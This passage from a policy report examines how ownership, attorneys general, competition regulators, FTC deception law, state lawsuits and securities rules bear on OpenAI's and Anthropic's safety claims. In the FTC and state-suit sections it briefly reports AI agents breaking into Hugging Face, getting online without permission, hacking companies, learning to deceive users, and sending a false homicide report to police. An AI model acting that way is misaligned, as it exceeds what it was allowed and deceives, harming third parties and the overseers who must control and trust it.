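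Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has since fallen, to about 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relies on a TechCrunch report about Microsoft's filings. Microsoft did not explain the latest fall, but new investment usually dilutes existing owners' stakes. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and SoftBank and Nvidia $30 billion each, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Joins IPO Race With Confidential S-1 Filing* (2026).

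Microsoft treats OpenAI as a related party in its accounts and does not add OpenAI's results to its own. It uses a method that accounting rules generally reserve for investors that have significant influence over a company but do not control it.

### How an owner can influence safety

An owner can affect a developer's safety decisions without voting on them. Microsoft has little formal power over OpenAI but much more influence through its contracts.

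| Channel | What Microsoft has | What it could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Shares, but no part in appointing OpenAI's directors | Very little, unless the Foundation gives up control |
| Board seats | None; it gave up its observer's seat in 2024 | Nothing formal |
| Information | A licence to models and products until 2032, and rights to some confidential research | Notice a problem before outsiders do |
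| Cloud and licence contracts | The position of main cloud supplier, with OpenAI's products normally appearing first on its Azure service | Slow OpenAI down, or release OpenAI's technology in its own products |
| Money | About $1.1 billion of promised investment still to pay; a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030 | Make known that it dislikes delay |

The October 2025 terms give Microsoft broad rights to information. It may use the confidential methods by which OpenAI develops its models, including models meant only for research or internal use. The Australian parliament lacked such access when it was trying to establish what OpenAI's internal agents had done. But a licence to use a technology isn't a right to inspect safety records, and neither company has published any term requiring Microsoft to warn anyone about a danger it finds.

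Money used to be Microsoft's strongest source of influence over OpenAI. But OpenAI raised $122 billion in the funding round that closed in March 2026, so losing Microsoft's last billion would barely affect it. OpenAI has also promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and much of the dependence is now Microsoft's on OpenAI. OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20%, though Infobae notes that neither company has confirmed the percentage.

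The contracts have also loosened. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider and that its own licence would no longer be exclusive. By then OpenAI had made a large deal with Amazon's cloud business. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows the company, says Microsoft suggested it might dispute this deal but did not go to court.

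### The clause on artificial general intelligence

For several years, Microsoft stood to lose important rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had. AGI usually means an AI system about as capable as a person across most kinds of work, but philosophers and computer scientists have never agreed on what counts. OpenAI's publicly stated definition, in Fortune's paraphrase, was a system that can perform most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human.

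OpenAI's founders did not want a single company to own something as powerful as AGI, so the contract denied Microsoft rights to it. But the clause gave both companies a financial interest in whether a model counted as AGI. OpenAI could free itself from its obligations by calling a model AGI, and Microsoft would want to dispute that. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately agreed on a different test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. That test is measurable, but it does not assess safety and has little to do with what most people mean by intelligence.

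In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. They also rearranged what would follow from one:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to the technology would end, along with Azure's exclusive position in offering programmers access to OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to confidential research, which would in any case end in 2030.
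- Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products until 2032, even for models beyond AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed that Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would have to stay below certain thresholds of computing power. The companies said only that these thresholds were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day. Some governments have considered controlling AI by the computing power that goes into it, and the two companies put such a rule in a commercial contract.

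The panel was better than letting OpenAI judge its own case. But the announcement left out who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see and whether they would publish their reasons. Governments, other developers and the public had no right to ask the panel for a ruling or to contest one.

The arrangement did not last long. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Under new terms in April, OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a programmer who had been tracking the wording, took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder and Directions on Microsoft read it the same way.

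They are probably right about the clause's main effects, since the payments no longer depend on a declaration and Microsoft has no exclusive licence left to lose. But the April announcement does not mention the panel or the research rights, so a finding of AGI might still end Microsoft's access to confidential methods before 2030. If the old terms had still applied in September 2026, OpenAI would have had a strong financial reason to call GPT-6 Astra AGI. The new terms removed one motive for exaggerating what a model can do, but left it unclear whether the expert panel would still check a claim of AGI.

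### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft's licence let it release OpenAI's models to the public itself, which an ordinary shareholder can't do. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that in late 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing search users in India without waiting for the board's approval.

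Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he corrected himself and said that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but approved them later. OpenAI's directors seem to have found out by accident. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, an employee mentioned the test to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman and Brockman had not brought it up.

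Both sides now more or less agree that Microsoft skipped the review. Its motive can only be inferred. Microsoft was preparing to relaunch Bing against Google, so it had reason to hurry, but the people running a small trial may also have thought the rule didn't apply to them. No serious harm from the trial has come to light. Whatever the motive, the companies had a process for testing models before release, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, bypassed it without the knowledge of the directors who controlled OpenAI. Microsoft then gave the public a false account, which it might never have corrected if a former employee had not spoken to a newspaper.

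### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had authority over the restructuring. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was in principle representing everyone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state. Jennings spent a year on her review and hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser. Her conditions for the restructuring appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and Bonta's appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

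Under these commitments, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual rule for public benefit corporations, whose directors weigh several purposes. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. California also obtained a promise that a contract would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. On paper, this is a stronger check than the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides and a board committee reviews.

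The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one other Foundation director was also not on the company's board. The rest may serve on both boards, so the directors who are supposed to supervise the company can be largely the same people who run it. They receive annual training on the difference between the two roles.

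The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is arguably a counterexample, but his reinstatement days later tends to support Weissman's view.

#### What the attorneys general can see and do

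Under California's agreement with OpenAI, the company's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations before these meetings and publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. A court in San Francisco decides any disagreements, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. This puts Bonta in a stronger position than the Australian committee, which had to rely on an executive flying in from the United States.

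The agreement gives the attorney general less authority over the safety of a particular model. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general may hire experts at OpenAI's expense to review those changes, but the agreement doesn't extend this to model releases. It also sets no deadline for reporting an incident such as the Medicare breach, although an official could reasonably ask about such an incident under the heading of "operations".

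The Foundation keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board can give up. The agreement also leaves open who decides whether something is a safety issue. A launch date, for example, affects both revenue and risk. If the company's directors treat it as a business matter, they may again consider shareholders' interests, and someone at the Foundation or in the attorney general's office would have to notice and object.

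Bonta's decision not to oppose the restructuring depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI misled him about how its safety committee works, he could presumably reopen the matter. Both officials promised to keep watch, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### The competition authorities

Regulators in Britain and the United States studied the partnership because of a different risk, that big cloud companies would take over their future competitors. British merger law recognises several levels of influence by one company over another, the lowest being "material influence" and the next control in practice. Moving up a level can count as a merger, which the authorities may investigate. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had acquired a high degree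 of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy in 2019 but had never moved up to control, so there was no merger to review. An official at the authority cautioned that this did not mean the partnership was free of problems.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles competition and consumer protection, used its power to demand documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff report of January 2025 described what the cloud companies had obtained by investing in the AI developers, including shares of revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusive terms. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, and the investors received sensitive technical and business information. The FTC's staff worried that these arrangements would make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for smaller rivals to compete.

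These inquiries produced the best official description of Microsoft's power over OpenAI before the restructuring, and their findings agree fairly well with Microsoft's own accounts. The inquiries produced no remedy for a misleading safety claim. An authority that found Microsoft in full control of OpenAI could have investigated a merger, but it would have examined the effects on prices and choice, and a merger can harm competition without making a model any more dangerous.

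### Anthropic's trust and Google's ownership of DeepMind

Anthropic tried to limit investors' influence earlier in its life. It is a public benefit corporation, and since 2023 it has had a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company. The trust's special shares let it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, but Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Google had not acquired even material influence over the company.

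The trust resembles the OpenAI Foundation in that both choose directors to protect a mission from the company's investors. But the trustees don't run a charity with a stake worth many billions, so they have less to gain, personally or institutionally, from a rising share price. Anthropic has disclosed that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company meant this as a safeguard against trustees who behave badly, but it is also a weakness, because it could help investors remove trustees who are doing their job properly when that is inconvenient. No state official has regular meetings with the trust comparable to Bonta's, because Anthropic was never a charity.

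Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and owns all of it. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. In 2023, Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI group. Responsibility is simpler in one respect, because the owner and the developer are the same company, so neither can blame the other. However, DeepMind has no separate board that could oppose Google, and outside shareholders can't force a change because Google's founders hold a majority of the votes in its parent company.

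### Whether a large owner adds accountability

The strongest argument for a large listed owner is financial disclosure, because a listed investor has to publish accounts and a private developer doesn't. heise online's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI* used Microsoft's figures to estimate that OpenAI had lost up to $12.1 billion in one quarter of 2025. The estimate is rough, because Microsoft calculates its gains and losses from what it would receive if OpenAI were wound up, which may not match its percentage of the shares. Without Microsoft's accounts, though, outsiders would have known even less. McKenna, who writes about accounting, noted that Microsoft didn't give meaningful details of the investment's value until October 2025, six years after it first invested. These figures also wouldn't help anyone judge whether a safeguard works.

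A big investor might also be a good critic of safety, since it has engineers who understand the product and customers who would blame it for a disaster. Amazon's reported warning about Claude Fable 5 suggests that investors sometimes find problems that developers have missed. An owner can be a forum under Bovens's definition of accountability, because it can ask questions and impose consequences. But the questions and answers normally stay private, and the owner's interests may differ from those of the people at risk. Services Australia had no way to learn what Microsoft knew about OpenAI's agents, or to ask Microsoft to intervene.

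The view that owners weaken safety rests on the Indian test, which is a real but small example, and on the crisis of 2023, whose connection with safety is disputed. It also rests on Microsoft's incentives. Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's sales and sells it computing power, so it loses income from both when OpenAI holds a model back. The events of 2026 don't clearly support this view. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, yet Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in that quarter was well above the average of about $6 billion a quarter in the previous financial year. Either Microsoft tolerated the delays or they cost it too little to complain about. A pause that visibly reduced Microsoft's revenue would be a better test.

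OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general raise a problem for the optimistic view because they deliberately exclude investors' interests from safety decisions. If this rule works, Microsoft cannot press OpenAI to hurry, but it also has no formal role in holding OpenAI to its word, which leaves supervision to the Foundation and the two attorneys general. If the rule fails, Microsoft can again press OpenAI to hurry, as critics fear, and has no duty to use its influence for the public.

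Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank have put more new money into OpenAI than Microsoft ever did. With several large owners, no single one can dominate OpenAI as Microsoft could in 2023, though they share an interest in its rapid growth. Amazon and Nvidia also sell products that AI developers need, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic.

OpenAI may soon have many more shareholders. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, but warned that the listing could be some time away because some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out while it was private. In September its chief executive, Altman, ruled out a listing before 2027 and gave safety as a reason, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. If that report is right, he thinks public shareholders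 would make caution harder. A listing would also require OpenAI to publish its accounts and a description of its risks at least 15 days before it began presenting the shares to investors.

Mint also reported that OpenAI was discussing with the Trump administration whether the US government should take a stake in the company. With a stake, the government would profit from the release of models that it might also need to stop. When the Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 offline within a day of hearing about a flaw, the government held no shares in the model's developer.

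## The FTC and the states: safety claims as possible deception

A government can use consumer protection law to challenge a developer's safety claims, even if it doesn't own part of the company or buy its models. A company that misleads its customers may be breaking this law, which covers chatbots as it does other products. In 2026 nine American states sued OpenAI on this basis. The FTC, which enforces the federal version of the law, began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

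### What counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC's 1983 policy statement, which courts have largely followed, defines deception. A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect whether people buy a product or how they use it. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as children or sick people, the FTC judges whether it is misleading from that group's viewpoint. The FTC presumes that claims about health and safety are material.

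The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that any customer was actually deceived. This makes deception easier to prove than fraud. The standard also suits safety claims, because a developer can sincerely believe in a safeguard that doesn't work.

A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A manufacturer that advertises without evidence that its helmet halves the risk of concussion breaks the law, even if the claim turns out to be true. How much evidence a company needs depends partly on how much harm a false claim would do and how much testing would cost. The FTC applied this rule to AI in 2024, when it accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000.

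Deception can occur outside advertising. Since the late 1990s the FTC has brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even when no law had required them to publish one. A safety framework is similar. If OpenAI promised to "halt further development" in certain circumstances and then carried on, the FTC could in principle treat the promise as deceptive. It would have trouble showing that the promise was material, because few people read the Preparedness Framework before choosing a chatbot. It would have a stronger case if a business had relied on a system card before building a model into its own product.

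The main weakness of deception law is that liability depends on whether a company's statements match the facts, so a developer that promises little faces less legal risk. Omissions count, but mostly when they make something else the company has said or done misleading. The ban on unfair practices partly fills this gap because it doesn't depend on a statement. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

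### What the FTC can order

The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. Its orders often last 20 years and can forbid a claim, require evidence for future claims and impose regular outside audits. They can also require changes to the technology itself, as in 2021, when the agency made Everalbum, a photo app that had misled users about facial recognition, delete the models it had built from their pictures.

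The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim. It can seek more than $50,000 per violation from a company that breaks an existing order or a specific federal rule, such as the one on children's online privacy. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle accusations that it had broken a 2012 order. The Supreme Court further reduced the financial risk of a first offence in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), when it ruled that the agency could not use its main injunction power to make companies refund customers. The FTC can still seek refunds, but through a longer process.

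A developer with no earlier order against it might therefore pay nothing for a misleading safety claim, at least to the FTC. An order over that claim would matter more for the developer's later claims.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September 2026. Chairman Andrew Ferguson had begun the investigation before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

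On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each was more than 50 pages long. The agency requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the subject was potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

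Investigators with both sets of documents could compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew at the time. The Australian committee that questioned OpenAI about the Medicare breach could not make that comparison. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and the agency has to go to court if the company refuses to comply, but the company can't decide on its own which records to provide.

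The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, though the agency would not name them. Anthropic filed its plans to sell shares the same day and warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models.

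The investigation also includes METR, a research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents involving their agents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), citing Reuters. METR may be more useful to the FTC as a witness than as a target, because it is a nonprofit, over which the agency has limited authority, and it has seen evidence that developers seldom show outsiders. As of early November, the FTC had taken no formal action against OpenAI or Anthropic and had given no date for the testimony.

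It isn't obvious what an FTC case would look like, because most of the victims in the incidents that have alarmed officials were not customers. Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police, and its agents reportedly tried to fill in visa forms on a State Department website. To prove deception, the FTC would need to identify a statement to Anthropic's customers that the incidents show to be false, perhaps a claim that its agents stay within their instructions. To prove unfairness, the agency would need to show substantial injury to consumers.

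Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots cause. He said logs showed the systems had been following instructions, not acting independently. If he is right, a developer can't easily blame the model, but the FTC would still have to identify a consumer who was misled or injured.

Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a group set up by President Trump that in October ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. He is therefore investigating companies' past conduct while helping to write the administration's policy for them. Anthropic, which was fighting the administration in court over military uses of Claude, warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate scrutiny. Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. But the evidence for favouritism is fairly weak, since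 OpenAI received a similar demand for documents and the FTC says Anthropic's executives are not the only people it wants to question.

### Florida's complaint

States have their own consumer protection laws, many modelled on the federal one, and they can usually seek fines for a first offence. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 under a law that allows fines of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted each misled user as a separate violation, the total could be very large. Florida law also requires judges to give great weight to the FTC's interpretation of deception.

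The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities, including the nonprofit Foundation, which Florida describes as responsible for the group's safety mission. It also names Sam Altman personally, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features to release. Florida wants the court to stop practices the state considers deceptive, hold Altman liable, and end what the state calls a public nuisance (conduct that endangers the community). The complaint expressly makes no federal claims, which should help Florida keep the case in state court.

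Florida argues that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable and safe when it was neither. On reliability, the complaint cites research in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about the news, and court fines against several lawyers who cited invented cases. On safety, it describes the deaths of two teenagers. Adam Raine's parents say ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, and Sam Nelson's parents say it gave him fatal advice about drugs. The complaint also alleges that the man who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025 had asked ChatGPT about the attack and his gun.

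Most of this evidence comes from newspapers, academic studies and other people's lawsuits. Florida states that it has personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims a party believes but can't yet prove. The state knows little about OpenAI's safety testing beyond what is public, but it can demand internal documents if the case survives OpenAI's early objections.

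### Testing a claim about teenagers

The complaint reproduces a LinkedIn post from OpenAI whose link reads "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". That statement is more promising for the state than most others in the complaint, many of which a court could dismiss as puffery, the vague boasting that the law allows because reasonable buyers don't treat it as fact. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is probably puffery, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" may be too. OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent beats people at certain data science tasks is different, because anyone with the test results can check it.

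The sentence about teenagers is somewhere in between. OpenAI can point out that "helps" promises very little and that "safe" has no agreed measure. But "by default" describes how the product works, and a parent would probably understand it to mean that protections are on without anyone having to change a setting.

Florida's best argument that this is misleading concerns those settings. It alleges that the free version had no age checks and that the paid version asked for an age without verifying it. Parental controls worked only if a family chose to link its accounts, and even then ChatGPT alerted parents only in "limited situations". Without a reliable way to tell that a user was 14, ChatGPT could hardly apply a teenager's protections by default. Florida also cites researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate who posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning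 and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury.

OpenAI can reply that some of this evidence is out of date, because the Center published its findings in August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls. Other studies in the complaint cover AI chatbots in general, or companion apps that behave quite differently from ChatGPT. The sentence would be accurate if ChatGPT automatically reduced some dangers for users it identified as teenagers, even if it missed others.

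The reasonable consumer here is a parent. Florida can argue that a parent shouldn't have to investigate how ChatGPT estimates ages before believing a plainly worded claim, and that a warning elsewhere doesn't correct a misleading headline. OpenAI can argue that every parent has heard that chatbots make mistakes. It can also argue that it requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, which in theory gives the parent a chance to look into the product first. The permission argument is weaker if, as Florida alleges, nobody checks whether the parent agreed.

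The state starts with an advantage on materiality because the claim is about a child's safety. Idaho, one of the states that sued later, argued that such claims made people trust ChatGPT and rely on it more, which brought OpenAI more users, data and revenue (Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*). OpenAI's best reply is that teenagers started using ChatGPT mainly for schoolwork, without reading the post on a professional networking site. That might reduce the damages, but the FTC's test doesn't require the state to show that any particular parent read the post.

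The state's case is strongest on "by default" and weakest on "safe". A court would need to know what ChatGPT did for an ordinary teenager's account when the post appeared, and what tests OpenAI had run by then. OpenAI would have a solid defence if it had measured how often its protections recognised teenagers and the results were good. Without such measurements, the FTC's rule on prior evidence would be a serious problem for it, although a state suing under its own law may have to prove more than a lack of evidence.

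#### Free speech

OpenAI could also invoke the First Amendment, but that defence is weak for an ordinary advertisement, because the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. It is stronger for an essay on AI risk or testimony to Congress, which contribute to public debate. A system card has features of both. The nearest precedent is probably *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). California's highest court held that Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, because the company was describing its own business to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling, so the question remains open elsewhere.

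Florida's claims about harmful answers raise a separate question of whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's chatbot output was speech. A state can largely avoid that dispute by relying on OpenAI's own marketing.

### The eight suits of 14 October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. All of their attorneys general are Republicans except Kris Mayes of Arizona, a Democrat. In December, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarized the allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks.

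This theory combines a claim about marketing with one about design. Arizona accuses OpenAI of hiding features that make ChatGPT simulate human compassion, according to KJZZ's *Mayes sues OpenAI, says chatbot exposes Arizona kids to serious harms* (2026). The alleged deception is partly an omission, because a teenager may not realise that the friendliness is a design choice that keeps people talking.

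The states also cited the behavior of AI agents, in addition to ChatGPT's conversations. Kansas described agents that got onto the internet without permission, hacked other companies and worked out how to deceive their users. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Iowa and Nebraska both cited the Hugging Face break-in. These incidents are relevant to deception because, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that it tests ChatGPT adequately. But the agents were doing internal tests, so OpenAI can argue that the incidents reveal little about the chatbot the public uses.

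#### What the states want

According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states are asking for OpenAI to pay fines, damages and the profits it made from young users who came to harm. They also want it to change how ChatGPT treats young users and to disclose the risks of its products clearly. The exact requests vary because each state has its own law.

Arkansas asked for much more, including a court order halting the testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards and restricting the development of models that can improve themselves, TheWrap reported. According to Geo News, the second restriction would depend on whether OpenAI can ensure that such models are aligned with human values. No federal agency has imposed similar restrictions on OpenAI.

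A court would have good reasons to hesitate before granting the request. Consumer protection law lets a judge stop a deceptive practice, but an experiment in a California laboratory doesn't deceive consumers in Arkansas. Public nuisance is a better fit because it concerns danger to the community, but state courts disagree about how far it extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it would not extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. The judge would also have to decide what "adequate safeguards" are, which OpenAI's framework leaves to the company's executives. Granting the request would give a single state judge more direct control over OpenAI's research than Congress has chosen to exercise.

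Kris Kobach, the Kansas attorney general, said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress. He said that members had introduced more than 150 bills and that most had not had a committee vote (HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026)). He compared the coordinated suits to those over tobacco and opioids. In a more recent case, Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. If the OpenAI cases end in a similar settlement, the states could get detailed safety rules without any court deciding whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

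#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it preferred policies that apply "to the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to an Associated Press report in Arab News. The company said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, skills or productivity. A low average can still include a small number of very heavy users, who worry the states most.

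OpenAI's best factual point is that in August it released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. The states' allegations may all concern earlier events. The release would not excuse OpenAI's earlier safety claims, but a judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made. Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for children, said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended. In its tests, ChatGPT did not identify which users were children. If that result is right, teenagers could still miss the protections unless OpenAI had another way of knowing their age.

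Geo News noted in October that the states had not yet established their allegations in court. By alleging deception, though, the states can avoid a difficulty that private plaintiffs face. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to make AI companies pay for harm regardless of fault, so victims would generally have to prove negligence. That is hard while there are few settled norms for reasonable AI safety work (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). In a deception case, the court can use the company's own statement as the standard.

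### Whether lawsuits discourage disclosure

Much of what the states know about OpenAI's agents comes from OpenAI. Kobach's complaint refers to a "torrent of instances" that the company had recently admitted. More than a dozen attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face break-in. When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced her suit, she quoted Altman's remark to Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits.

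A company watching this could reasonably conclude that it should disclose less. Without OpenAI's email, the Medicare breach might have stayed secret. If such disclosures lead mainly to lawsuits, the companies that look hardest for incidents will suffer most, and those that keep poor records will seem safer than they are. The FTC's interest in METR could similarly make developers less willing to let outside researchers examine their failures, if the government can then demand the researchers' notes.

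The opposing argument is that deception law penalises the difference between what a company says and what it knows, and disclosure reduces that difference. A developer that reports a failure promptly and corrects its marketing is in a much better position than one whose staff knew of the failure while the old advertisement kept running. Staying silent is also risky, because former employees talk about failures and the owners of hacked systems sometimes notice the intrusion.

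Both arguments are partly right, because a report helps the company avoid misleading people in future but is also evidence that an earlier claim was false. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, though accidents and crimes are excluded. A similar scheme for AI could stop regulators from basing a fine on a prompt report, while letting them act on deceptive advertising they discover by other means.

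The Super Intelligence Force's order that companies report incidents immediately gives them less choice about reporting, at least on paper. But it doesn't obviously protect a company from an attorney general who might use the report against it.

### Claims made to investors

Securities law gives a company that sells shares to the public another reason to disclose. Anthropic published its registration statement (S-1) on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after it raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The statement has 335 pages, 93 of which describe risks. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

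Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued under a registration statement can sue if it misstated a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing they investigated the claims with reasonable care, so they have a financial reason to question a safety claim before publication.

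The antifraud rule under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers statements that mislead investors, including those in blog posts, interviews and system cards. Investors who sue must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets, can also bring cases. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after two fatal crashes, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX aircraft. In one press release at issue, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown.

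Anthropic's S-1 contains safety claims as well as warnings. The company told investors that it has strict guardrails and access programmes designed to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also promised to keep testing models before release, but acknowledged that it could not guarantee its measures would work (Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*). That caveat protects Anthropic if a safeguard fails, but it would help much less if Anthropic skipped the tests, because Anthropic controls whether it runs them.

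Developers often express safety judgements as beliefs, as OpenAI did when it wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion. An investor told that a company "believes" its model is safe may reasonably assume that the company has tested the model and isn't ignoring its own experts.

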